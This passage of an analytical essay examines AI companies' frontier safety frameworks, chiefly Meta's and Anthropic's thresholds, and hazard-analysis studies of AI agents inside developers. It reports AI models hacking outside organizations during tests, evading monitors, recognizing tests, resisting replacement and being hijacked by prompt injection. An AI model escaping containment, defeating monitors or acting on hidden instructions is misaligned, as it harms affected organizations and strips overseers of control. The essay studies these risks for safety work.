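SaferAI, the group behind the nine cyberattack models, made the best-known attempt to grade the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria are grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

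The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost every company failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specify the capability at which it would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

The last of these concerns coverage. Companies had chosen their domains without a method for finding what they had left out. A backward analysis has the same weakness whenever its list of end states comes from a single meeting.

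The percentages warrant some caution because SaferAI develops and promotes quantitative risk modeling, so a framework that relies on qualitative judgment was bound to score badly. The graders also relied on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Anthropic has since completely rewritten its framework, so its 2025 score applies to a policy no longer in force.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

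In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met one of its thresholds, the one for automated research, without pointing to a test that any model had passed. Anthropic gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that plausibly results, in substantial part, from AI doing the research.

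"Dramatic" means twice the rate of progress, and the policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9.

Two years of 9-fold gains would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. This is much more demanding than doubling the gain from 9 to 18, and Anthropic stresses that it also differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much. It has to "observe or expect" the doubling.

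Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change excluded cases in which AI helps enormously but progress from other sources slows, so that the overall rate of progress stays flat.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold,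 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about the company's trajectory, not about that particular model.

METR had meanwhile spent eleven weeks examining the same question with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted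 for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

A threshold of exactly 2 sits in the middle of that range, so the data could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, and knowledgeable people disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low at that date. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the figure was 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations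 still leaned toward the threshold not having been crossed by then.

Acting on expectations makes sense here because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research that caused it, so a company that waited for a clear result would always respond late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

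It is also unclear how much the decision changes. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company commits to delaying it only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems. Its policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that this requirement does not yet apply.

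An analyst working backward from a bad outcome could avoid much of the argument over whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times the old rate. In its filing, Anthropic warned that as AI does more of the company's work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. The analyst could turn that warning into an end state, such as "Anthropic trains a model and nobody can reconstruct afterward who or what changed its training data." The pathways to it would include missing logs, reviewers with too little time, and an AI system that edits the records of its own work. Most of those could happen even at 1.4 times the old rate, and keeping logs would be worthwhile at any rate.

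## Meta's framework: from catastrophic outcomes to capability tests

Of all the AI companies' rules, Meta's come closest to a backward analysis. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 7, 2026) begins with a list of catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta looks for threat scenarios, which are events that could be enough to produce it. Meta then works out what a model would have to be able or inclined to do to contribute to each scenario, and tests its models for those abilities and tendencies.

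Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and then works back to capability tests because capabilities change with every new model, while the outcomes a company wants to prevent stay much the same. Thresholds tied to outcomes should therefore last longer than thresholds tied to capabilities.

### Outcome-based thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold limits the processing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, which is the most direct measure but the hardest to estimate. Meta uses the third kind, an outcome-based threshold, which describes how someone might use AI to cause an unacceptable outcome and depends on how much a given model would help. This connects the model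 to real harm, but the Forum warns that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to write.

Whether a company starts from outcomes or capabilities may make little practical difference for a well-known danger. In May 2025, the Forum compared its members' rules on biological weapons and found that they used nearly the same criterion, which was whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Meta had started from outcomes and most of the others from capabilities. The two approaches are more likely to differ in what they cover when companies have not already agreed on the dangers.

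### Four criteria for inclusion

Meta includes an outcome in the framework only if it meets four criteria. The illustrative examples in the last column are not Meta's.

| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meta can identify a causal pathway and simulate at least one scenario along it | A war that starts because several governments' AI advisers misread one another, since no test could simulate the governments |
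| Catastrophic | The harm is large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | The permanent loss of 1,000 people's pension records |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale, with that skill or at that cost without general-purpose AI | A faulty software update by an AI agent that closes hospitals across a country, as a human engineer's update could |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the damage at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | Years of small errors in millions of people's benefits, which the government could repay |

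The "net new" criterion probably excludes the most pathways, because it rules out familiar accidents even if AI makes them much more common. A human analyst could also write a false intelligence report, so the near miss over the Chinese ship would probably fail this criterion even if it had started a war. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet all four criteria and leaves them to its other safety processes.

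Meta applies the criteria somewhat flexibly. One of its cyber outcomes is large losses from long-running scams, in which criminals may groom each victim for weeks. These losses are not instantaneous, so Meta presumably considers the stolen money unrecoverable. Meta also plans regular workshops with experts to find new outcomes and scenarios, and acknowledges that it cannot anticipate them all.

### Following one cyber outcome to its rating

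The outcome that Meta calls "Cyber 1" shows how the method works from start to finish.

| Step | What Meta specifies for Cyber 1 |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcome | AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Threat scenario | AI contributes substantially to breaking into a network with typical security, for example to demand a ransom, with much less money or time than attackers would need without frontier AI |
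| Enabling capabilities | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms; personalized phishing on a massive scale; malware that evades detection; mapping complex networks faster than a professional |
| Simple tests | Hacking puzzles with one target and few defenses |
| Complex tests | Attacking a defended network of several machines, or automating a step that currently holds attackers back |
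| Example of a "high" result | The model completes one difficult, realistic network attack within ten attempts and triggers no alerts |

Cyber 1 is a rather weak end state. Meta gives no figure for "large-scale" or "significant", whereas California's law puts numbers on both casualties and property damage. The outcome also partly describes AI's effect on attackers' costs. An investigator could confirm that an attack had shut down a hospital, but would find it much harder to show that AI had made the attack cheaper.

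Meta uses the simple tests to decide whether a model needs the realistic ones. It measures "pass@10", the probability that a model solves a puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and does not require the realistic tests. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk "high" and will not deploy it until the realistic tests are complete.

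The gate is more cautious than 75 percent suggests. If a model solves each puzzle with probability p on a single attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 0.75 when p is about 0.13. If all the puzzles in a category were equally hard, a model that failed 87 percent of its attempts would still have to take the complex tests.

Meta may deploy a "high" model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". It rates a model "critical" only if continued development alone could contribute substantially to a scenario, or if deploying the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough in the planned deployment.

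Meta therefore chooses which abilities to test based on the catastrophic outcome, but uses a score on puzzles to decide whether to examine the rest of the pathway. From that decision onward, its method is much like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Pathways that the gate could miss

The gate makes sense for attacks the model carries out by itself, because a model that cannot break into one poorly defended machine is unlikely to get through a guarded corporate network. But a low score rules out only the pathways that depend on skill at these puzzles.

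Meta lists phishing as an enabling capability. A model could write excellent phishing emails but do badly at cryptography and software flaws, so the puzzles would give Meta no reason to test it further under Cyber 1. Meta's separate assessment of scams might reveal its phishing ability.

The larger gap is the case where an attacker compromises a weak model with broad permissions. Suppose a model scores 60 percent in every category, and a water company lets it adjust the pumps. An attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's email, and the model sends the command the attacker wants. The model needs no hacking skill because the company has already given it access.

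Meta's results show that a low score on hacking puzzles does not make a model hard to hijack. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.1, which is more capable and better at hacking, in July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), hidden instructions in a test called AgentDojo succeeded on the first attempt 11.9 percent of the time against the older model and 0.7 percent against the newer one. Even 0.7 percent may be too high for an agent that reads a lot of mail. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50 percent.

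The framework addresses prompt injection, the technique of hiding instructions in material that a model reads. Meta acknowledges that such instructions could make a deployed model act in unintended ways. It tests for this in common uses of agents and adds defenses such as LlamaFirewall, which screens inputs and checks the model's reasoning. However, Meta sets no risk threshold based on the test results.

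Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, makes the same separation. It lists agents' high-risk actions as one of four channels of cyber risk, and explains that these actions can go wrong through unreliability (mistake), malicious users (misuse) or hidden instructions (compromise). Yet Meta based the model's cyber rating solely on its capabilities and reported the prompt injection results elsewhere.

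Meta comes close to the water company example in a list of "emerging" outcomes, which it considers potentially catastrophic but cannot yet test well enough to include. Meta notes that attackers could exploit AI systems that run water treatment plants or power grids. But its sample scenario is about swarms of drones, and a possible first test is whether a model can land a simulated drone on a piece of furniture. A model that fails this test could still be able to open a valve at a water plant.

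### Loss of control as the failure of safeguards

Meta's two end states for loss of control are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor a model while it operates. Neither is a final harm, because neither loss in itself hurts anyone.

Meta gives three reasons for this choice. Many pathways to loss of control depend on the same few control mechanisms failing, the final harms may be impossible to foresee, and the mechanisms exist today, so Meta can test whether a model could defeat them. Focusing on these shared mechanisms resembles the CCE team's search for the trunk of the tree. It also means Meta doesn't have to predict what an uncontrolled system would do.

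Meta explicitly assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result if an AI system stopped performing as intended. Without this assumption, neither outcome would meet Meta's own "catastrophic" criterion.

Four scenarios lead to these outcomes. AI development could speed up until new behaviors appear faster than Meta can evaluate them, or a model could behave differently in use than in tests. Once in operation, a model could disable its monitors or adapt its behavior to avoid detection. Meta starts with simple tests, as it does for cyberattacks, such as whether a model can pursue a second, conflicting task without doing its main task much worse. Meta rates a model that passes none of these tests "moderate or lower".

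Monitoring can also fail when the model does nothing to cause it. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The phrase "loss of ability to monitor" would cover this, but in both of Meta's monitoring scenarios the AI defeats a monitor. Testing how well a model evades monitors will not show whether the monitors are running. An analyst would be more likely to find this pathway by working backward from the outcome without assuming that the AI must be the cause.

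Meta's emerging outcomes include some human failures, such as staff who rely on AI for supervision and lose the skills they need to step in effectively when a system malfunctions. The list also includes a model that escapes containment by copying itself off the company's servers or acquiring computing power.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta (2025) published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It covered only misuse, with scenarios in which people might use a model to cause a cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe. A model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

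Meta argued that each scenario was an essential part of the pathway, so nobody could use a model to reach the outcome if the model did not uniquely enable that part. This is true only if every pathway includes that part and no other model can supply it. If two companies' models could each guide a terrorist through the same step, neither would uniquely enable it, but the terrorist could still use either one to carry out the attack.

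Version 2 mostly replaces this standard with "substantially contribute", meaning the model is a material factor in the outcome. It keeps "uniquely enable" only for one of the two routes to the critical threshold. Meta also broadened Cyber 1, which originally required a fully automated attack on a network with the best available protection. The new version covers attacks that AI only assists and networks with typical protection, but it adds the requirement of large-scale harm. Meta reworded all three cyber outcomes within 14 months, so they have been less stable than Meta's argument for starting from outcomes implies.

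The thresholds became easier to reach, but the actions attached to them sound milder. "Stop development" became "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the change in wording, because Meta could already proceed under the 2025 version once it had reduced the risk enough.

Three days after the first version appeared, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) criticized it on four grounds:

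- **It covered only misuse.** Version 2 answers this by adding loss of control, though it has no outcome for mistakes and no threshold for prompt injection.
- **The word "uniquely" was unclear.** Version 2 answers this in part. "Substantially" sets a lower bar, but two experts could still disagree about what counts as a material factor.
- **A model had to have all the capabilities a scenario required.** Version 2 largely answers this, since a good score in one category of puzzles, or on one simple test for loss of control, is enough to require further testing.
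- **Nothing obliged Meta to follow it.** A company cannot fully answer this in its own policy. California and New York have since directed large developers to set thresholds, but Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk still decide which threshold a model has reached.

Another weakness of the 2025 version was its baseline. Meta asked whether an outcome was possible with "existing tools and resources", which already included other companies' AI. As rivals released stronger models, a new model would have seemed to add less danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a shifting goalpost. Version 2 mostly fixes this by comparing outcomes with what would be possible without general-purpose AI. However, its description of uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, still includes existing AI models in the baseline.

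Version 2 also leaves Meta considerable discretion over the critical threshold. One way a model can reach it depends on whether Meta can reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could avoid the rating by planning a narrower release, perhaps to a few vetted customers, without changing the model. A narrower release may be a sensible way to reduce the risk from users, but it does much less to reduce the risk of the model causing harm inside the company.

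### The Muse models

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, which powers its Meta AI assistant. It then assessed Muse Spark Contemplating, which uses several agents at once to reason for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives it the same ratings as Muse Spark. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9, when Meta opened the model to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools.

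| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved within ten attempts (Cybench) | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Flaws in real software reproduced on the first attempt (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Complete attacks on networks of several machines | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate | "High" not ruled out |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High |
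| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Overall risk after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The weakness in the 75 percent gate is a gap in the rules, but it did not affect the ratings of Muse Spark or Muse Spark 1.1, because Meta ran the complex tests on both models. Muse Spark's overall score of 79 percent also means that it exceeded 75 percent in at least one category.

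Meta was also cautious about Muse Spark 1.1's cyber abilities. It declined to rule out "high" even though the model completed only one of the ten network attacks, once in 20 attempts, and wrote working exploits for only 5 of 869 known flaws within two hours. Meta added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring of users' activity over time. With those in place, prompts designed to defeat them obtained prohibited hacking help 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 43 percent for three rival models.

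Muse Spark 1.1 came close to the maximum score on Cybench's puzzles less than three months after Meta's report on its predecessor, so Meta now uses Cybench only as a gate. This supports Meta's argument for anchoring thresholds to outcomes, since Meta can replace the test and keep Cyber 1.

The link between outcome and test is much weaker for scams. In its framework, Meta promises to look for the largest obstacles scammers face, such as moving stolen money and managing tens of thousands of fake accounts, and to test whether AI removes them. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta instead tested whether the model could persuade a skeptical simulated victim in conversation, and acknowledged that this skill is not the main limit on the scale of fraud. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model would not contribute to the outcome.

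Some of Meta's limits are also generous. On questions relevant to biological weapons, its example criterion requires safe responses at least 80 percent of the time, but only 40 percent under adversarial attack. A model could give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the attacks and still meet this criterion. Muse Spark did much better than the basic requirement, refusing 98 percent of the time.

Muse Spark came closer to the limit on a test of misaligned behavior in agents, such as resisting replacement. Meta reports that it scored 47.7 percent, against an example limit of 50 percent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit and the score in the same month, so readers cannot tell whether Meta chose the limit before seeing the score. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 percent.

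Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking skills, agreed with Meta in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model could manage the early stages of an attack but not a complete one. Apollo Research, another outside tester, complicated the assessment by finding that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta followed up and found that this affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of those three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

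One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios is a model whose behavior in tests does not predict its behavior in use. In its detailed report, Meta admits that behavioral tests cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. Meta is less careful in its public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which presents the evaluations as confirming that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to pose such risks.

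### The breach during a cyber test

On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside organization during a test of its cyber abilities. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular, which was running the test with Meta, had accidentally left the model with internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in the organization's systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations.

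If The Information is right, the model that broke into a real organization had completed only one of ten simulated network attacks. The two results are compatible because the simulations measure whether a model can get through a long series of obstacles, whereas a real organization may have one flaw that is easy to exploit.

No report of the breach describes harm on the scale of Cyber 1, so it was not one of Meta's catastrophic outcomes. It still tests the framework because a similar breach could do far more damage at a hospital or a power company. The closest match is escape from containment, which is on Meta's emerging list. Meta had identified the general danger but set no threshold for it, so its July rating for loss of control covered evaluation and monitoring, not containment.

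Meta's main safeguards, refusals and user monitoring, were also not positioned to prevent the breach because they protect the public product. Meta usually tests a version without those protections to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, so isolating the test becomes more important. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who at Meta can approve running a model with fewer cyber refusals, what standards govern the isolation of such tests, and whether anyone was watching in real time.

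An analyst working backward from "our model attacks another organization" would have good reason to ask the same questions, but Meta's process for getting from Cyber 1 to a risk rating does not include them. The framework's section on preparing a robust evaluation environment concerns whether test results predict how a model will perform in use. It does not require Meta to check that the model cannot reach the internet.

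## What backward analysis found that other assessments missed

Pathways to harm are harder to find before an incident than after one. Once one of Meta's models had broken into another organization, it was obvious that someone should have checked the test's internet connection. Three studies have tried to find such pathways in advance for AI agents that work inside AI companies, and each found some that would not show up in tests of the model alone.

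### An agent that the company does not trust

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a safety case sketched by Korbak and colleagues. In it, an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The agent can read confidential code and browse the web. A weaker model that the company trusts, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor all check the agent's work. The software that connects them wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

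Mylius began with six losses to the company and 18 hazards, then followed one loss (of intellectual property) and one hazard that could cause it (the agent sending sensitive data outside). Mylius asked the four STPA questions about how the system's commands can become unsafe, then traced four of the answers to possible causes.

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Causes that Mylius identified |
|---|---|---|
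| Staff shut down the agent | They act too late after an attempted leak | Managers want to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
| The software wipes the agent's memory | Some of the memory survives | The wipe has a bug, and nothing confirms that it worked |
| The software asks the auditor to check suspicious work | The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
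| The agent asks to use the company's files | It stores information there that outlasts the wipe | The automatic checks miss patterns of small changes |

Mylius sorts the causes into human, organizational, operational, technical and feedback factors. A capability test could measure how persuasive the agent is, which matters for the auditor, but it could not show that security staff cannot overrule a research manager or that nobody confirms the memory wipe.

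The list is useful, but it doesn't measure how much STPA adds. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't count the causes the sketch omitted. Some entries in the analysis, such as shutting down an agent that has leaked nothing, would lose research time without exposing any code. Mylius also acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

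The wording of the hazard also narrows the search. It specifies that the agent sends the data, so it excludes cases where an employee copies the same code for a rival. The pension administrator's end state avoided this problem by not mentioning the agent.

### A coding agent at a generic developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent that a frontier AI company uses internally. They asked how people could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to any company's internal records, so they modeled a generic developer based on laws and companies' public documents. They assumed that this developer already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what agents can access.

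They applied three methods to this developer. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) checks whether a written description of how an organization will run a system is complete and consistent. STPA looks for unsafe commands, as before. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) looks for ways ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause trouble even when nothing has failed.

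STECA produced the most findings. The description contained 21 control relationships, and Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points on which it was incomplete or inconsistent. Many concerned controls that exist but may be too slow or too small, such as human reviewers who have to keep up with a growing volume of code. The public documents had much more detail on monitoring and access controls than on who is responsible for them. Four tasks had no named person or team to carry them out:

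- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can reach;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the summaries that California requires every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The backward analysis also found that a senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that the documents name nobody with the matching power to cut back a model's use. This gap is slightly narrower than it sounds because, in the paper's own table of controls, the same officer makes "scaling decisions" that can restrict the scope of deployment. The documents still don't name anyone who can pull back a model that staff are already using.

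The STPA identified a shutdown order that arrives too late, because the warning reaches safety staff slowly or approval takes too long. In the description of the composite developer, people review a suspicious session about half an hour after it ends, and some sessions last a day. The half-hour figure comes from OpenAI and the day-long sessions from Anthropic, so the composite can have a gap that neither company has, or at least not to the same degree.

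FRAM led to four patterns in which good safeguards get worse through normal use:

- The company relaxes its rules for developers, agents, reviewers and monitors at the same time, because all of them face the same workload and the same growing trust in the agent.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent writes so much of the code and so many of the tests that its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
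- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the two match instead of judging the code for themselves.

Relaxing several rules at once matters especially for fault trees because it could make code review and monitoring fail together, just as an attack could make the hospital's approver and backups fail together.

These patterns are not properties of the model, so a capability test could not have found them. A particular company may not have these problems, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that a task with no publicly known owner may have one in private. They used language models to generate and group some of the possible scenarios. They don't rank their findings because they have no data on how often such problems occur, and they expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find different hazards. They also report two patterns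 that they dropped, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

The study is also weaker evidence for starting from consequences than it first appears, because only STPA starts from losses. STECA, which found the 50 items, the four tasks without an owner and the missing power to pull a model back, starts from a document. FRAM starts from everyday activities and works forward to what might go wrong. These results support looking at the whole organization, which an analyst can do from several starting points.

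### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm through scheming inside the company. They reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and where it is running. They tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that it fell short.

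Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any concerns. The team then drew a diagram of the system, brainstormed pathways to severe harm, checked the logic and evidence, and wrote three counterarguments.

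Their drawing of the system had 11 components, including the model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who review its work. DeepMind had tested only the model. The reviewers described four types of pathway that involve the rest of the system:

- A misaligned model does routine work on the company's safety tools and weakens them, and a more capable successor later takes advantage.
- Staff hand over more and more work until nobody understands it well enough to step in, which could happen even with an aligned model.
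- A misaligned model acts on its own, with help from its surroundings. Its instructions and stored memory tell it where it is running, and the software around it lets it combine steps that look harmless one at a time.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake, so the model can do severe harm without stealth or situational awareness.

The last two directly challenge DeepMind's argument. If the surroundings can supply part of what the model lacks, a low score for the model alone does not establish that the whole system is safe. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

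The review, published in April 2026, listed a badly isolated test environment with an internet connection as an example of excessive access. In August, Meta disclosed that its model had broken out of a test that accidentally gave it internet access. This is better evidence than a match found in hindsight, because the review listed the pathway before Meta disclosed the breach. But the review listed many pathways, and Anthropic documented models getting around such restrictions also in April, so an analyst could have learned about the danger without working backward.

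Some of the review's other evidence is weaker. To show that severe harm does not require stealth, the reviewers cite two software errors. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold for financial losses at $1 billion, which Knight Capital's loss did not reach. Both cases were also accidents, whereas most of DeepMind's paper is about scheming. They count against the safety case mainly because its headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader than the argument supporting it.

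DeepMind explained what it meant by the headline claim before the review began, and the reviewers let it comment on a draft, but the review's main text contains no reply from the company. DeepMind's own paper had already raised several of the same objections, including that AI agents may act too fast for human oversight and that its tests may be too narrow. The reviewers do not credit DeepMind with the point that the surrounding software can make up for abilities the model lacks.

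### Extra findings and better coverage

A second look at a system tends to find something new whatever method the analyst uses. In all three studies, the backward analysis either came second or was the only assessment. Nobody gave a capability team another four person-months with Gemini for comparison.

At the end of the DeepMind review, the reviewers went back to the concerns they had written down on first reading, before the structured work. Together, those notes already included many of the points the team later developed. They also included a few significant points that the structured review never took up, such as the observation that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. The reviewers had spent the previous weeks studying safety cases, so their first reading was not naive. Still, much of what the review found may be due to six experienced outsiders reading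 the document carefully.

Each method has only one team, so differences between methods are hard to separate from differences between people. The three studies are also not fully independent. Fillingham and Walpole worked on both the generic developer and the DeepMind review, and Carlucci and colleagues thank Mylius for comments. The studies agree that over-reliance on AI erodes oversight, but some of that agreement may come from shared training and conversation.

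A longer list of pathways may also cover little additional risk. None of the three studies estimates how much risk its findings account for, so we cannot tell from them whether the added pathways matter.

### Comparisons in other industries

Engineers in other fields have compared hazard-analysis methods on the same system, sometimes counting what each method found. They usually compare fault trees and STPA, which work backward, with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward. In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects on the whole system.

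*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) came closest to a fair comparison. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analyzed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and each group used a different method on each system. The researchers then counted the safety requirements the groups wrote down, meaning things the software must do to prevent an accident.

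| Method | Starting point | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An accident | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | A component | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | A loss | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The direction of the analysis cannot by itself explain the results. STPA and fault trees both work backward, but STPA did best and fault trees did worst. FMEA, which works forward, came between them. STPA's questions about commands and feedback may matter more than its starting from losses.

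STPA also took longer. Per minute, it produced about 45 percent more requirements than fault trees but only 10 percent more than FMEA. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions, so they might have found more with longer ones.

The numbers have other limits. Each group merged its members' findings into one report, so the comparison depends on nine reports, three for each method. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their categories of requirement partly on the work of Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, so the categories may have favored that method.

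The shares of requirements also add up to exactly 100 percent. They would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Each share therefore seems to be one method's portion of everything the students wrote, with any duplicates counted separately. It does not measure what share of the real requirements that method found.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not react, then compared the results with their earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Of the 30 distinct hazards, 13 appeared on both lists. STPA described the causes in more detail, but FMEA found about as many software hazards, which STPA's supporters would not have expected. Neither method found any hazards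 caused by human error, perhaps because the driver does little in this system.

Evidence from the nuclear industry is more favorable to STPA but includes no counts. NRC staff who learned the method used it to find real flaws in instrumentation and control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. If those teams had finished first, the staff also had the advantage of a second look. Williams and Clark (2019) describe research for the US power industry that concluded no single method was adequate for the hazards of digital controls in nuclear plants. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining ideas from STPA and fault trees.

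The collision-avoidance study supports combining FMEA and STPA over using either alone. An engineer using only FMEA would have missed nine of the 30 hazards, and one using only STPA would have missed eight.

### Estimating what both analyses missed

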